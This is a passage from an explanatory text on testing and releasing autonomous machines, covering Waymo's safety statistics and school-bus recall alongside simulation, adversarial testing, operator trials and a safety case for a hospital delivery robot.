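The best-known statement of the problem is Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety* (2016), which estimates how far driverless cars would have to travel to demonstrate their safety. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95 per cent confidence that driverless cars have a death rate no higher than this, they would have to cover 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at 25 mph, would need about 12.5 years. Estimating their death rate to within 20 per cent would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so a few million miles without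 an injury would be enough to show that the injury rate is no higher.

### The largest record so far

Waymo has now driven almost that far. Its latest published figures cover 271.3 million miles without a human driver, through June 2026, in five American metropolitan areas. Its cars were in seven crashes that injured a pedestrian, 93 per cent fewer than the 93 that average human drivers would have had over the same distance. Waymo had earlier reported a 92 per cent reduction in a peer-reviewed paper covering 56.7 million miles.

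The seven crashes come from reports that companies must file with NHTSA, and include every crash in which anybody claimed an injury, whoever was at fault. Waymo calculated the 93 from police-reported crashes in the same counties, leaving out motorways and giving more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. It also raised the figure to account for the roughly 32 per cent of injury crashes that drivers don't report to the police.

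Waymo marks the pedestrian result as statistically significant but gives no numerical confidence interval. Seven events are few enough for chance to matter. A standard calculation that treats the 93 as exact gives a range of about 84 to 97 per cent for the true reduction.

The comparison is open to several objections. Average drivers include drunk and distracted ones, and Waymo says nobody knows how many miles sober drivers cover locally. The benchmark doesn't adjust for time of day, and none of the cities gets much snow. According to Quartz (2026), analysts object that the cars use only urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance.

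Rough calculations can test some of these objections. Without the correction for unreported crashes, the benchmark falls from 93 to 63 crashes. If sober, attentive drivers had half as many crashes as average drivers, it would fall again to about 32. Seven crashes would still be 78 per cent below that benchmark.

The evidence also comes from Waymo, whose researchers wrote the papers, though other researchers can check the crash reports. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which insurers fund, did its own study of about 50 million miles and found 81 per cent fewer crashes with injuries, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds*. Crashes that a person would normally report to the police were 68 per cent rarer overall but 4 per cent more common in Austin, where the sample was small. But the IIHS relied on Waymo for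 the mileage. Its injury figure also includes people in cars, so it supports the pedestrian result only indirectly.

Waymo pools the miles driven by all its software versions, because splitting them would leave too few for each version. The pooled record is good evidence that its cars have injured far fewer pedestrians than average drivers would have, but it is weaker evidence about the newest version.

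The record is still too short to judge deaths, as Waymo itself says. At the national rate, average drivers would have had about three fatal crashes over this distance. *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* describes a motorcyclist who ran into the back of a Waymo in September 2025, fell, and died after another car hit him. The Waymo may not have been at fault, but the benchmark also counts crashes regardless of fault. Even one death over the whole distance would put the upper bound on Waymo's rate at about 1.7 per 100 million miles, which is above the human rate. This death comes from federal crash reports that cover only June 2025 to May 2026, and any deaths outside that year would raise the bound further.

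Pedestrian deaths are rarer still. If pedestrians account for about one in six American road deaths, average drivers kill a pedestrian about once every 550 million miles. They would have about a 60 per cent chance of driving as far as Waymo has without killing one, so even a record of no pedestrian deaths would prove little.

In ordinary collisions, deaths plausibly fall at about the same rate as injuries, since a car that brakes earlier hits fewer people and hits them more slowly. This assumption is less reliable for unusual failures, such as the Cruise taxi that moved off with a woman underneath.

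### Scenario catalogues

A company that can't wait for dangerous encounters to happen can create them in tests, using a scenario catalogue. This is a list of situations, each with exact starting conditions and a criterion for passing, such as "a child steps out of a doorway 60 cm ahead, and the robot doesn't touch her". The catalogue is useful for catching old faults that return after an update, because engineers can repeat the same situations with every version.

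A catalogue of test scenarios can't reveal a situation that nobody put in it, and its size can hide this. In *Generating Realistic Safety-Critical Scenarios for Vehicle-Pedestrian Interactions*, Pu, Xie and colleagues (2026) generated more than 198,000 simulated episodes from eight intersection scenarios. The episodes vary widely in speed and timing, but they provide no information about situations outside those eight scenarios.

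The share of scenarios passed also doesn't give the accident rate, because a robot that passes 99 out of 100 may fail the one that happens every afternoon. If engineers train the network on the catalogue, it may learn the listed cases without learning the general rule, as may have happened with the refusal training in HazardArena.

### Simulation

Simulation lets engineers run thousands of encounters overnight without endangering anyone. It is particularly good at showing how a controller copes with crowds. *TASC* (2026) tested a learned controller for a wheeled service robot, and it collided with simulated pedestrians in these shares of its runs:

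| Version | 5 pedestrians | 7 pedestrians | 10 pedestrians |
|---|---|---|---|
| As trained | 4.5% | 8.6% | 17.4% |
| Without usable information on time to collision | 28.8% | 40.4% | 56.5% |
| With a stop when a collision is less than 0.5 s away | 3.8% | 7.7% | 16.4% |

The table shows that the controller depends heavily on one input, and that a very late stop hardly helps. The hospital robot needs 0.6 seconds just to brake from top speed. The researchers also ran the controller on a real robot, but it reacted only to virtual pedestrians and did not perceive the people in the room. They say this tested the control interface, not whether the results carry over to real people.

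The simulated people are a common weakness in these tests. *End-to-End Safe Social Navigation via Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Perception* (2026) trained its robot among simulated people who could not see it, so that it would learn to take full responsibility for avoiding them. To make the tests more realistic, it then let the people see the robot, and they slowed down and gave way. Many people in a corridor do make way, but a visitor with her back turned can't see the robot, so a safety test should include both conditions.

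Existing simulators also often assume perfect observations, according to *NavIsaacLab* (2026). If a simulated robot always knows where everyone is, the test can't show whether a robot relying on cameras would miss a wheelchair user with a blanket over her legs.

A simulator can also be too strict. *Learning Social Navigation from Internet Videos in the Policy State Space* (2026) built simulated streets from videos that people had filmed while walking. When the researchers replayed the walkers' own paths, the simulator counted a collision in 28 per cent of episodes, although the walkers presumably hadn't bumped into people that often. The robot's controller succeeded in 92.6 per cent of episodes, but this doesn't show that it walks more safely than a person, because the simulator may misjudge where people are or how much room they need. Replaying real encounters is an easy check, and every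 simulator should undergo it before anyone trusts its collision rate.

### Steering a simulated person into danger

Random simulation wastes most of its runs on people who walk past safely. A search program can instead choose the simulated person's actions, measure how close each run came to an accident, and change the actions to try to get closer on the next run.

*Testing Robot System Safety by creating Hazardous Human Worker Behavior in Simulation* (Huck, Ledermann and Kröger, 2021) does this for a small factory. A worker fetches parts for a robot arm, and a driverless cart takes the finished ones away. The worker should walk to the store, pick up a part, wait for the cart to pass, walk back, put the part down and wait again. Six steps with four possible actions each give 4⁶ = 4,096 sequences. The researchers ruled out impossible ones, such as putting down a part before picking it up,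 which left 266.

The program measured how far each sequence was from the correct one by counting the basic errors needed to produce it: an action added, left out, replaced or swapped with the next. It simulated the sequences with the fewest errors first. Each run got a risk score:

- 0, if the robot moved slower than a chosen speed, typically 0.25 m/s
- between 0 and 1 if it moved faster without touching the worker, rising as the distance shrank
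- 1 plus the ratio of the contact force to the permitted force, if it hit the worker

The program then tried to raise the scores of the most dangerous sequences by adjusting the worker's walking speed and where he put down the part. A score above 1.7, meaning contact at more than 70 per cent of the force limit, counted as a hazard.

The researchers had built flaws into the system so that there would be something to find. The search found a worker's hand in the path of the arm and a worker in the path of the cart. They repeated each kind of search ten times and counted the hazardous behaviours it found, on average:

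| Simulation runs allowed | Random search | Most dangerous sequences first | Dangerous sequences more often |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 17.2 | 16.9 | 11.9 |
| 500 | 26.7 | 34.0 | 23.7 |

With 500 runs, the best search found about a quarter more than random search did, but with 300 it found no more. This is probably because 500 runs let the program try all 266 sequences once and use the other 234 runs for adjustments, whereas with 300 it tried only 180 sequences. One of the two guided searches did worse than random search with both budgets.

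The 34 hazardous behaviours averaged about three errors in six steps, so some of them may be very rare. Nobody ran every possible behaviour, so the share of hazards the search missed is unknown. Huck and colleagues stress that the method can find violations but can't guarantee safety, and that their simulated worker never strays from his walking path.

A team that runs a search only once may miss a flaw. Huck, Ledermann and Kröger (2020), in *Simulation-based Testing for Early Safety-Validation of Robot Systems*, planted three flaws in a robot cell, including a missing piece of fence that let a worker lean round the scanner. Their two guided searches found each flaw in eight to ten of ten attempts, while random search found each in three to eight.

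The method needs changes for the hospital robot. Huck and colleagues assumed that the machine always reacts the same way to the same behaviour, which is reasonable for a pre-programmed arm. A learned controller may react differently if the light changes slightly, so each sequence needs many runs. The score also should not treat slow movement as harmless, because this robot could still press a patient against a wall too hard at 0.25 m/s.

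A search for dangerous scenarios can also go wrong by simulating people who behave unrealistically. Wang, Dogar and colleagues (2026), in *Realistic adversarial scenario generation via human-like pedestrian model*, warn that simulated pedestrians trained to get run over can make cars overcautious. They instead used a model of how people perceive and decide, with 100 different sets of abilities and habits. For each simulated person, a program ran 60 simulations to find the arrival time at which the car and the pedestrian came closest to meeting. Unsafe encounters arose only for certain people under certain conditions, so a test with one standard pedestrian could have missed them all.

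He, Erickson and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Assistive Robustness Via the Natural-Adversarial Frontier*, make realism adjustable. They trained simulated patients to make an assistive robot fail at scratching an itch, with a penalty for moving unnaturally:

patient's score = −(robot's reward) − λ × (distance from natural movement)

When λ is zero, the simulated patient does anything that makes the robot fail, and when λ is high, the patient moves naturally. The researchers tried many values to look for failures that need only slightly unusual movement. Designers should fix these first. The researchers report that this method found failures more effectively than people did by hand, and that it helped predict how the robot performed with real users. But "natural" meant similar to another simulated person, so any mistake in that model carries over to the results.

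### Dummies and chaperones

Staged trials with dummies test the real brakes, floor and scanner. Engineers can push a child-sized dummy out of a doorway on a rail, measure the force of any contact, and repeat the trial in poor light. These trials would reveal faults that a simulation may leave out, such as a worn brake or a scanner that misses footrests.

Trials with dummies reveal little about how people behave, because a dummy moves only as the engineers planned. Even a hundred runs without a failure show only that the failure rate is below about 3 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. Results can also depend on the choice of dummy. Air bags passed tests that used a dummy the size of an average man, and those tests missed the danger to smaller people. Similarly, a network may recognise a familiar dummy in a bright shirt better than a patient in a grey dressing gown. The team should therefore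 vary the dummies' size, posture and clothing, and keep some dummies out of the training data.

In a supervised trial, the robot makes real deliveries while a chaperone walks beside it with a stop button. This is the first test to include people whose behaviour the testers did not plan. It can reveal behaviour that nobody had listed, such as a patient hanging her handbag on the robot's arm, but it is too short to show that serious injuries are rare.

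The chaperone also changes the result, because people behave differently around a supervised robot and each press of the button prevents the team from seeing what would have happened next. Kalra and Paddock note that car developers analyse such interventions afterwards to judge whether the car would have crashed. The hospital's team should do the same, and count every intervention that prevented contact as a failure. Chaperones may also stop paying attention after a few uneventful days, as the operator in Tempe did.

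Near misses happen often enough to count. If people pass within 30 cm of a fast-moving robot 20 times a day, a week of counting is enough to tell whether a change has halved that number. The count is misleading if near misses and injuries happen to different people, as in the earlier example of the louder warning.

### Testing the operators

The operator needs a test as well, but almost anyone will do well in a short demonstration at a quiet desk. The test should reproduce the real job, with eight robots, other calls waiting, and all the alerts that would accompany a fault, which Boeing's simulator left out.

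Hazards also have to be rare in the test. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered pictures resembling baggage X-rays. The volunteers missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the pictures contained one, but 30 per cent when only one in a hundred did. At the remote desk, somebody is beside the robot at one stop in 50. A test in which half the pictures contain a person could therefore make the operators' miss rate look several times lower than it is.

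At the normal rate of one hazard every two days, testing with 200 hazards would take over a year. One staged hazard per shift is a workable compromise between realism and testing time. The team can also run some shifts with one hazard an hour. If operators miss a larger share of hazards at one per shift than at one an hour, the miss rate in real use is probably higher still, because hazards there are even rarer.

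Test sessions should last a whole shift, and some should run through three in the morning. A 20-minute test ends before attention fades. The volunteers who watched engine gauges became complacent only after about 20 minutes.

The participants should have the normal training but not know when the hazards will appear or what they look like. An engineer from the manufacturer is a poor stand-in because she knows that something is about to happen, which camera the network has trouble with, and what the right response is. She may also want the product to pass. Employees are poor stand-ins for bystanders for the same reason. An employee who steps in front of the robot knows it will stop, so he stands still in clear view, while a visitor may jump sideways.

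Employees are much more useful as attackers. The physicist who reproduced the Therac-25's fault, for example, knew the machine well. The manufacturer should ask its engineers to make the robot fail in every way they can, but it should leave their results out of the error rate.

For safety, operators should see recorded pictures or robots with locked wheels. Testers can tell them in advance that some shifts will contain staged hazards, but not which ones.

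### A test plan for the delivery robot

The hospital can't wait eight years, but it can test the network and the protective-stop circuit separately. Suppose the network drives at a person in fewer than 1 in 10,000 encounters, and the circuit fails to prevent contact in fewer than 1 in 1,000 of those cases. If the two fail independently, contact happens in fewer than:

1/10,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/10,000,000

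By the 3/n rule, that takes 30,000 encounters without a failure for the network and 3,000 stops without a failure for the circuit. Each bound has 95 per cent confidence, so both hold with at least 90 per cent confidence. Most contacts don't cause a serious injury, which leaves some margin.

The weak point is the assumption that the network and the scanner fail independently. A black coat reflects little light, so both a camera and a laser scanner may have trouble detecting it. If half of the network's failures involve such coats, and the scanner misses one in 20 of those coats, the contact rate is at least 1 in 400,000, or 25 times the target. The staged stops should therefore concentrate on whatever makes the network fail.

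| Test | Amount | Stop and fix when |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario catalogue, in simulation | The 50 scenarios from the hazard analysis, 1,000 runs each | The robot hits or traps anyone |
| Search with a simulated person | 20,000 runs, with five planted flaws | The search misses a planted flaw, or finds a real one |
| Staged stops with dummies | 3,000, including wheelchairs, crouching children and black coats | The circuit fails once to stop the robot in time |
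| Operators | 20 people, ten shifts each, one staged hazard per shift | They miss a 13th hazard |
| Supervised trial on the wards | Two robots, 30,000 encounters, day and night | Anyone is touched, or only the circuit or the chaperone prevents it |

The tests run in this order so that the robot encounters patients only after it has passed the others. At one a minute, the staged stops take 50 hours. The five planted flaws test the search program. If it can't find them, its failure to find other flaws is weak evidence that there are none. The limit on operator misses is based on the same kind of statistics as the 3/n rule. With 200 hazards, the team can conclude that the true miss rate is probably below 10 per cent if operators miss no more than 12. Because each operator faces ten hazards, the team should also check whether a few people account for most of the misses.

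After a failure, the team must find the cause and change something before restarting the count. Otherwise it could repeat the trial until the network passed by luck. A network that drives at people in exactly 1 in 10,000 encounters has a 5 per cent chance of a clean trial, but a 40 per cent chance of at least one clean trial if the team runs ten. The hospital should therefore ask to see every trial, including the ones the manufacturer abandoned.

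With two robots, the supervised trial takes 12 days. The team has to repeat it, along with both simulated tests, each time it retrains the network. The circuit's 3,000 test stops remain valid as long as nobody changes the circuit, the brakes or the speed cap, though the team should add stops to test any new weakness in the network. A manufacturer retraining every month would need chaperones in the corridor for 12 days of each month.

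## Deciding on release and correcting the machine in use

The supervised trial has ended without anyone being touched, and somebody has to decide whether the robots may run without chaperones. Suppose this is the manufacturer's head of safety. She didn't run the tests and can't repeat them, so she needs a document that shows how the results support the claim that the robot is safe enough. Engineers call it a safety case: a structured argument, with evidence, that a machine is acceptably safe for a stated use. The top of the hospital robot's safety case might look like this:

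- On the four ward floors, the robots seriously injure someone in fewer than 1 in 10 million encounters.
  - The network drives at a person in fewer than 1 in 10,000 encounters. (Evidence: the supervised trial.)
  - The protective-stop circuit fails in fewer than 1 in 1,000 of those cases. (Evidence: the staged stops.)
  - The two rarely fail together. (Evidence: staged stops with black coats and whatever else confused the network.)
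  - People behave as they did in the trial. (Evidence: very little.)

The last line is the weakest, because 12 days with two robots can't show how porters will treat them a year later. She would not have noticed this weakness from a folder of passed tests.

UL 4600, which the American standards organisation UL first published in 2020, lists topics that a safety case for a self-driving machine has to cover, such as vulnerable pedestrians, maintenance mistakes and misuse. The company has to address each one or explain why it doesn't apply. The standard doesn't set an acceptable level of risk or prescribe particular tests, but the company has to choose safety performance indicators, which are measurements that would show a claim in the safety case to be false.

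ISO/PAS 8800, a December 2024 specification for road vehicles that use AI, covers the trained part in more detail, including what the network has to achieve, what data it needs, how engineers show that it works, and how they monitor it after release. For the hospital robot, this would connect the "fewer than 1 in 10,000" figure to the number of wheelchair users in the training recordings. Both documents are useful checklists for the robot, though neither is binding on it.

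A safety case can also hide a danger, because its writers usually want to conclude that the machine is safe. In 2006 a British military aircraft, Nimrod XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger, partly because its writers assumed that an aircraft with decades of service was safe. The head of safety could ask someone outside the project to argue in writing that the robot is unsafe, and read that argument before the safety case.

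### One limit for everyone is not enough

An acceptance criterion is the level of risk at which the manufacturer will release the machine. If the criterion is based on total injuries, the manufacturer may release a machine that moves harm from one group to another. Suppose porters with trolleys now suffer 0.25 serious injuries a year, mostly to their backs, and cause 0.05 to patients and visitors. By the earlier estimate, the robots would cause 0.12 a year, all to bystanders. Total injuries would fall by 60 per cent, from 0.3 to 0.12, but injuries to bystanders, who never agreed to the risk, would more than double.

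Bystanders need dividing up too. If frail patients account for a tenth of the fleet's 3.65 million encounters a year, the earlier estimates give these rates:

| | Encounters a year | Serious injuries a year | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mobile adults | 3,285,000 | 0.014 | 1 in 235 million |
| Frail patients | 365,000 | 0.105 | 1 in 3.5 million |
| Everyone | 3,650,000 | 0.12 | 1 in 30 million |

The fleet's overall rate is well below the limit of 1 in 10 million, but the rate for frail patients is almost three times the limit. Applying the limit to each group would stop the release until the designer brought their rate within it, for example by slowing the robots outside the wards where these patients walk.

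### Assumptions that can turn out false

The estimates depend on assumptions about people, so the safety case should name each assumption and say what would show that it is false. For the hospital robot:

| Assumption | Sign that it is false | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Frail patients account for at most a tenth of encounters | A ward's monthly count exceeds an eighth | The robots slow to 0.3 m/s on that ward |
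| People rarely run in these corridors | The scanner measures someone running towards a robot more than once a week | A lower speed cap at those hours |
| People keep as far away as they did in the trial | Passes within 30 cm of a fast-moving robot rise by half | The team repeats the supervised trial |
| The operator misses fewer than one in ten people beside a stopped robot | Five misses in a batch of 20 staged pictures | A nurse beside the robot confirms each restart |
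| Staff leave the scanner uncovered | The robot's self-test finds it covered twice in a month | Someone asks the staff why before the robot returns |

Each sign that an assumption is wrong should be able to appear before anyone gets hurt. Uber had such a sign in Tempe, where its operators routinely encountered people crossing away from crosswalks, but nobody had written down that the software assumed people crossed only at crosswalks.

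The team should calculate the thresholds from the assumed miss rate. If an operator misses exactly one person in ten, as assumed, five or more misses in a batch of 20 would occur in only about one batch in 23, so five misses are a fairly good reason to act. Two misses are no reason to act, because two is the expected number. The team should also agree on the responses before release, because it is harder to decide once acting means taking a working robot away from a busy ward.

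### The law in December 2026

In the EU, the manufacturer must sign a declaration that the machine conforms to the law, which from 20 January 2027 is the Machinery Regulation. The manufacturer's risk assessment must include reasonably foreseeable misuse. As in ISO 12100, misuse is reasonably foreseeable if the behaviour that leads to it is predictable.

The regulation also has new rules for control systems with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic" that work with some autonomy:

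- The risk assessment has to cover hazards that could arise as the behaviour evolves in the intended way after sale.
- The system must not make the machine act outside its defined task and movement space.
- Where software performs a safety function, the machine has to be able to record data about its safety decisions, and these records have to last for a year.
- It must be possible to correct the machine at any time to keep it safe.

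If a self-evolving system based on machine learning performs a safety function, an independent body must take part in assessing it before sale. The hospital robot's designer avoids this requirement by leaving the protective stop to the second scanner, which makes the safer design cheaper to certify.

The regulation doesn't define "self-evolving", so it's unclear whether the term covers a network that changes only when the manufacturer retrains it. A cautious manufacturer will assume that it does.

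The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, would have placed duties on machines that rely on AI for safety. Under an amendment that entered into force in July 2026, those duties do not apply directly to machinery, but the European Commission can add AI requirements to the machinery law instead. A robot could still fall under both laws if it also did something on the AI Act's separate list of high-risk uses, such as deciding which emergency patients to treat first.

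American law regulates vehicle safety mostly after release. Carmakers certify their own vehicles, and a manufacturer that finds a safety defect has to report it to NHTSA and remedy it free of charge. Software counts as part of the vehicle, so a recall may only require the cars to download an update. The recall procedure puts the defect, its cause and the remedy on public record, and NHTSA can later open a recall query to check whether the remedy was adequate. Waymo favours further discussion of how recalls should work for software that changes over time, according to EcoloAuto's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (2026).

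### School buses in Atlanta and Austin

In a recent example, NHTSA is checking a correction that concerns school buses. Drivers in Georgia and Texas must stop when a school bus is letting children on or off with its red lights flashing and stop arm out.

On 22 September 2025, a driverless Waymo car in Atlanta came out of a side street to the right of a stopped school bus. The car stopped, then drove round the front of the bus and down its left side, passing near children who were getting off. A media report about the car led NHTSA to open an investigation on 17 October. NHTSA judged in *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) that other such incidents were likely, partly because Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week.

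Waymo first explained that the car had approached from an angle where the lights and stop sign weren't visible, according to ConsumerAffairs' *How do self-driving cars behave around school buses*. Waymo's December recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), instead describes a software problem. The software had a feature to keep the cars from holding up priority vehicles, including buses. A new release, which most cars received in mid-September, changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. As a result, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and started moving again.

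The feature already existed and became dangerous only when Waymo changed the predictions it relied on. Testing the feature alone would have missed this. Finding the problem would have required repeating the old school bus tests with the new predictions.

The first event that Waymo traced to this fault also happened on 22 September, but it's unclear from the filing whether it was the one in Atlanta. The car in the filing slowed to 5 mph (8 km/h) and continued, whereas the Atlanta car stopped first, according to NHTSA. If the lights were out of view in Atlanta, the car there may have had a separate problem.

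Most of the reports came from Austin, where school buses have cameras that record vehicles passing the stop arm. By 20 November, the Austin school district had counted 19 violations by Waymo cars since the school year began, or about 1.5 a week. In one, the car passed the bus while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road, according to the district's letter in NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025).

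Waymo's engineers identified the fault in October while investigating a rise in such events. On 30 October an internal safety committee decided to send out a correction without waiting for the next regular release. Between 5 and 17 November, Waymo updated all 3,067 affected cars so that they no longer prioritized clearing the road over waiting for the bus. It decided on a recall on 2 December and filed it on 10 December, after all the cars had been updated. Waymo attributed 12 traffic citations to the fault and reported no collisions.

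### The request to stand down

In its letter of 20 November, the district asked Waymo to stop operating "immediately" while school buses were running, until it had made more thorough software changes. KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025) gives the requested hours as 5.20 to 9.30 a.m. and 3 to 7 p.m. Five of the 19 violations had come after Waymo wrote on 5 November that updates were in place, according to Quartz's *Waymo has a school bus problem*. Some of those five may have involved cars still waiting for the update.

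Four days later Topka, the head of NHTSA's defects office, emailed Waymo to ask whether it had stopped or planned to (*School Bus Follow Up Austin*, 2025). Waymo refused. It said it believed its recent software fixes had improved safety enough (Axios, *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*, 2025).

Waymo had an argument for continuing to operate during those eight hours a day. Its cars injure far fewer pedestrians than average drivers do, so more people might have been hurt if its passengers had taken ordinary taxis instead. The company also claimed to do better than human drivers around school buses. In CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*, Waymo's safety chief says human drivers in Austin used to commit more than 10,000 school bus violations a year.

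That total covers every driver in the district, while Waymo had only a small share of the traffic. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, estimates roughly that Waymo's record was perhaps ten times worse than that of human drivers. To settle this, someone would have to divide the violations by the number of stopped buses that each group met, and neither Waymo's claim nor Koopman's comes with those figures. (Koopman was the main author of UL 4600 and is a frequent critic of the industry.)

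Waymo also had options short of stopping altogether. Koopman suggests putting safety drivers in the cars or using bus-tracking apps to keep the cars away from school buses. Either measure would have kept most of the benefit Waymo claimed. The district's request was reasonable because the cars had a known fault near children and there was no evidence yet that the correction worked. Waymo should at least have accepted a narrower restriction.

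The violations continued, and by mid-January 2026 the district had counted 24, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. That was five more in roughly five school weeks, compared with the seven or eight expected at the old rate. If the update had made no difference, there would still be about a one in four chance of seeing five or fewer.

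### The agent who answered "No"

One of the five involved a person. At about 7.55 a.m. on 12 January, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin to pick up students, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop for it. Three ordinary cars then passed the bus from behind.

A Waymo car asked a remote assistance agent in Novi, Michigan, "is this a school bus with active signals?" While it waited for an answer, another car drove past the bus. The agent answered "No", and the Waymo car set off and passed the bus while its stop arms were still out. A car behind it did the same. Nobody was hurt. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives this account and says the cause is still under investigation.

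Five of the six vehicles that passed the bus had human drivers, which supports Waymo's point that people routinely break this rule. But the Waymo car had already done the right thing before the remote agent undid it.

The NTSB has not said what the agent could see. The picture may have been poor, or the stop arms may have been outside it. The other cars driving past may also have made the bus look inactive. An inquiry that stopped at "the agent gave the wrong answer" would miss these possible causes, just as blaming the hospital's operator would obscure the fact that the picture came from the wrong camera.

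The question itself can also be criticized, because a wrong "no" sends the car past children, while a wrong "yes" only delays it by perhaps half a minute. The design should therefore make "no" harder to act on, for example by requiring the agent to mark the retracted stop arm in the picture, or by keeping the car stopped while its own cameras detect flashing red lights.

Even good agents will make a steady number of mistakes in a large fleet. Waymo says its cars meet thousands of school buses a week. Suppose they meet 5,000 with active signals, refer one in ten to an agent, and get a wrong answer 1 per cent of the time:

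5,000 × 1/10 × 1/100 = 5 errors a week

One per cent is low for a human error probability. The 11 per cent estimated for the hospital's operator would produce 55 errors a week. If Waymo doubled its fleet, the number of errors would double, even though no agent had become less careful.

If the November update only stopped the software from setting off to clear the road, it could not have prevented these errors. The filing mentions other improvements around school buses but doesn't describe them. An engineer who tested only for the original fault could have found it completely fixed while cars continued to pass buses based on an agent's input.

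### The query of November 2026

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA closed its first investigation and opened recall query RQ26006 into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to determine whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo finished the update, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). The total number is confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), a blog post based on NHTSA's filing.

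The update may have helped a good deal even though most of the incidents came after it, because the period after it was much longer. The faulty release was in wide use for about nine weeks before Waymo finished the update, and roughly 36 school weeks followed before the query. If NHTSA had identified 100 incidents, 40 before the update and 60 after, the rate would have fallen from 4.4 to 1.7 a week, a drop of more than 60 per cent. The update didn't end the problem, but a query isn't a finding that the remedy failed.

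Waymo replied that it had made "significant improvements" around school buses and had received no citations since March 2026. This is encouraging, but a citation requires a camera or witness to catch the pass and someone to follow up. The first event in Waymo's recall filing led to no citation. The period also includes the summer holidays, when few school buses run. The number of passes per 1,000 encounters, taken from the cars' recordings and checked against the bus cameras, would be much better evidence.

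The NTSB's separate investigation and the inquiry into the collision with a child in Santa Monica are both continuing. The board's final report on the school buses may explain the agent's answer.

### After an incident

The first step after an incident is to restrict the machine's use until the cause is known. Waymo did this after one of its empty cars detected floodwater on a 40 mph road on 20 April 2026 and drove in at reduced speed. The same day, Waymo stopped its cars from driving at times and places where they were likely to encounter flooding on fast roads. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes this restriction as the interim remedy while Waymo works on the software. Waymo could have similarly restricted driving on streets with school bus stops.

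A restriction helps only until someone lifts it, as Waymo's freeway service shows:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Six cars drive past closure signs into construction zones in Phoenix; Waymo restricts freeway driving until it has made changes |
| 18 May | Seven cars enter lanes with active construction near San Francisco |
| 19 May | Waymo restricts freeway driving until it can find and address the causes |
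| 17 June | It files a recall of 3,871 cars |
| July | Freeway rides resume |
| November | Three cars enter a closed construction zone near Burlingame, California |
| 11 November | California bars Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways |
| 19 November | Waymo files another recall, with the remedy unfinished |

Waymo twice restricted the service, made changes and started again, and the cars then entered another construction zone. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) covers the events up to June, and Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026) reports the resumption in July. The public record doesn't show what result Waymo required before it restarted. California now bars Waymo's robotaxis from freeways until the company demonstrates that its corrections are effective, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction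 zone incidents* (2026). Waymo has since stopped freeway driving nationwide, as The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* (2026) reports.

Suppose the hospital robot has just trapped the wheelchair user's foot. The hospital can require a nurse beside the robot to approve every restart, whatever the remote operator thinks, instead of stopping all eight robots. With 24 stops a day at three minutes each, this takes 72 minutes of nursing time daily.

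Next the team looks for causes both in the machine and at the operator's desk. It would find several, including the camera facing the wrong way and the "resume" command that let the robot move despite the obstacle. It should then ask how else a robot could restart beside someone, because correcting the camera view wouldn't help if the operator selected the wrong robot.

Before anyone changes the design, the team decides how it will measure success, so that it can't later choose whichever number happened to improve. The measure has to count the harm and not just the fault. For example, "no robot restarts with a person within reach" covers every cause, while "the correct camera opens after a stop" is easy to achieve and would not cover the others.

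The team also has to decide how long to count errors after the correction. By the earlier estimate, the operator would restart a robot beside a person about once every 18 days. Even if the correction did nothing, there would be a 37 per cent chance of no such error in 18 days, so two or three weeks without one is weak evidence that the correction worked. By the 3/n rule, the team would have to count for three times as long, or 54 days, to bring that chance down to 5 per cent. In Austin, where the old rate was 1.5 violations a week, two school weeks without one would have been equally good evidence that the rate had fallen.

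The nurses can keep patients safe during those 54 days. The operator answers as usual, but the robot acts on the nurse's answer, and the team compares the two. The team should see about 26 stops with a person beside the robot, and at the old rate the operator would have missed three of them. Testing the operators on 200 staged pictures adds precision. If they miss none, their true miss rate on such pictures is probably below 1.5 per cent.

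When the hospital lifts the restriction, someone other than the manufacturer should keep counting incidents. Waymo had its own monitoring, but the cameras on Austin's school buses gave the school district figures that didn't depend on the company. The hospital could similarly keep a short form next to the robot's charging station, where ward staff record what the robot did and who was nearby. If a nurse reports on day 60 that a robot moved off with a patient's hand on it, the hospital reinstates the restriction and the team goes back to looking for causes.
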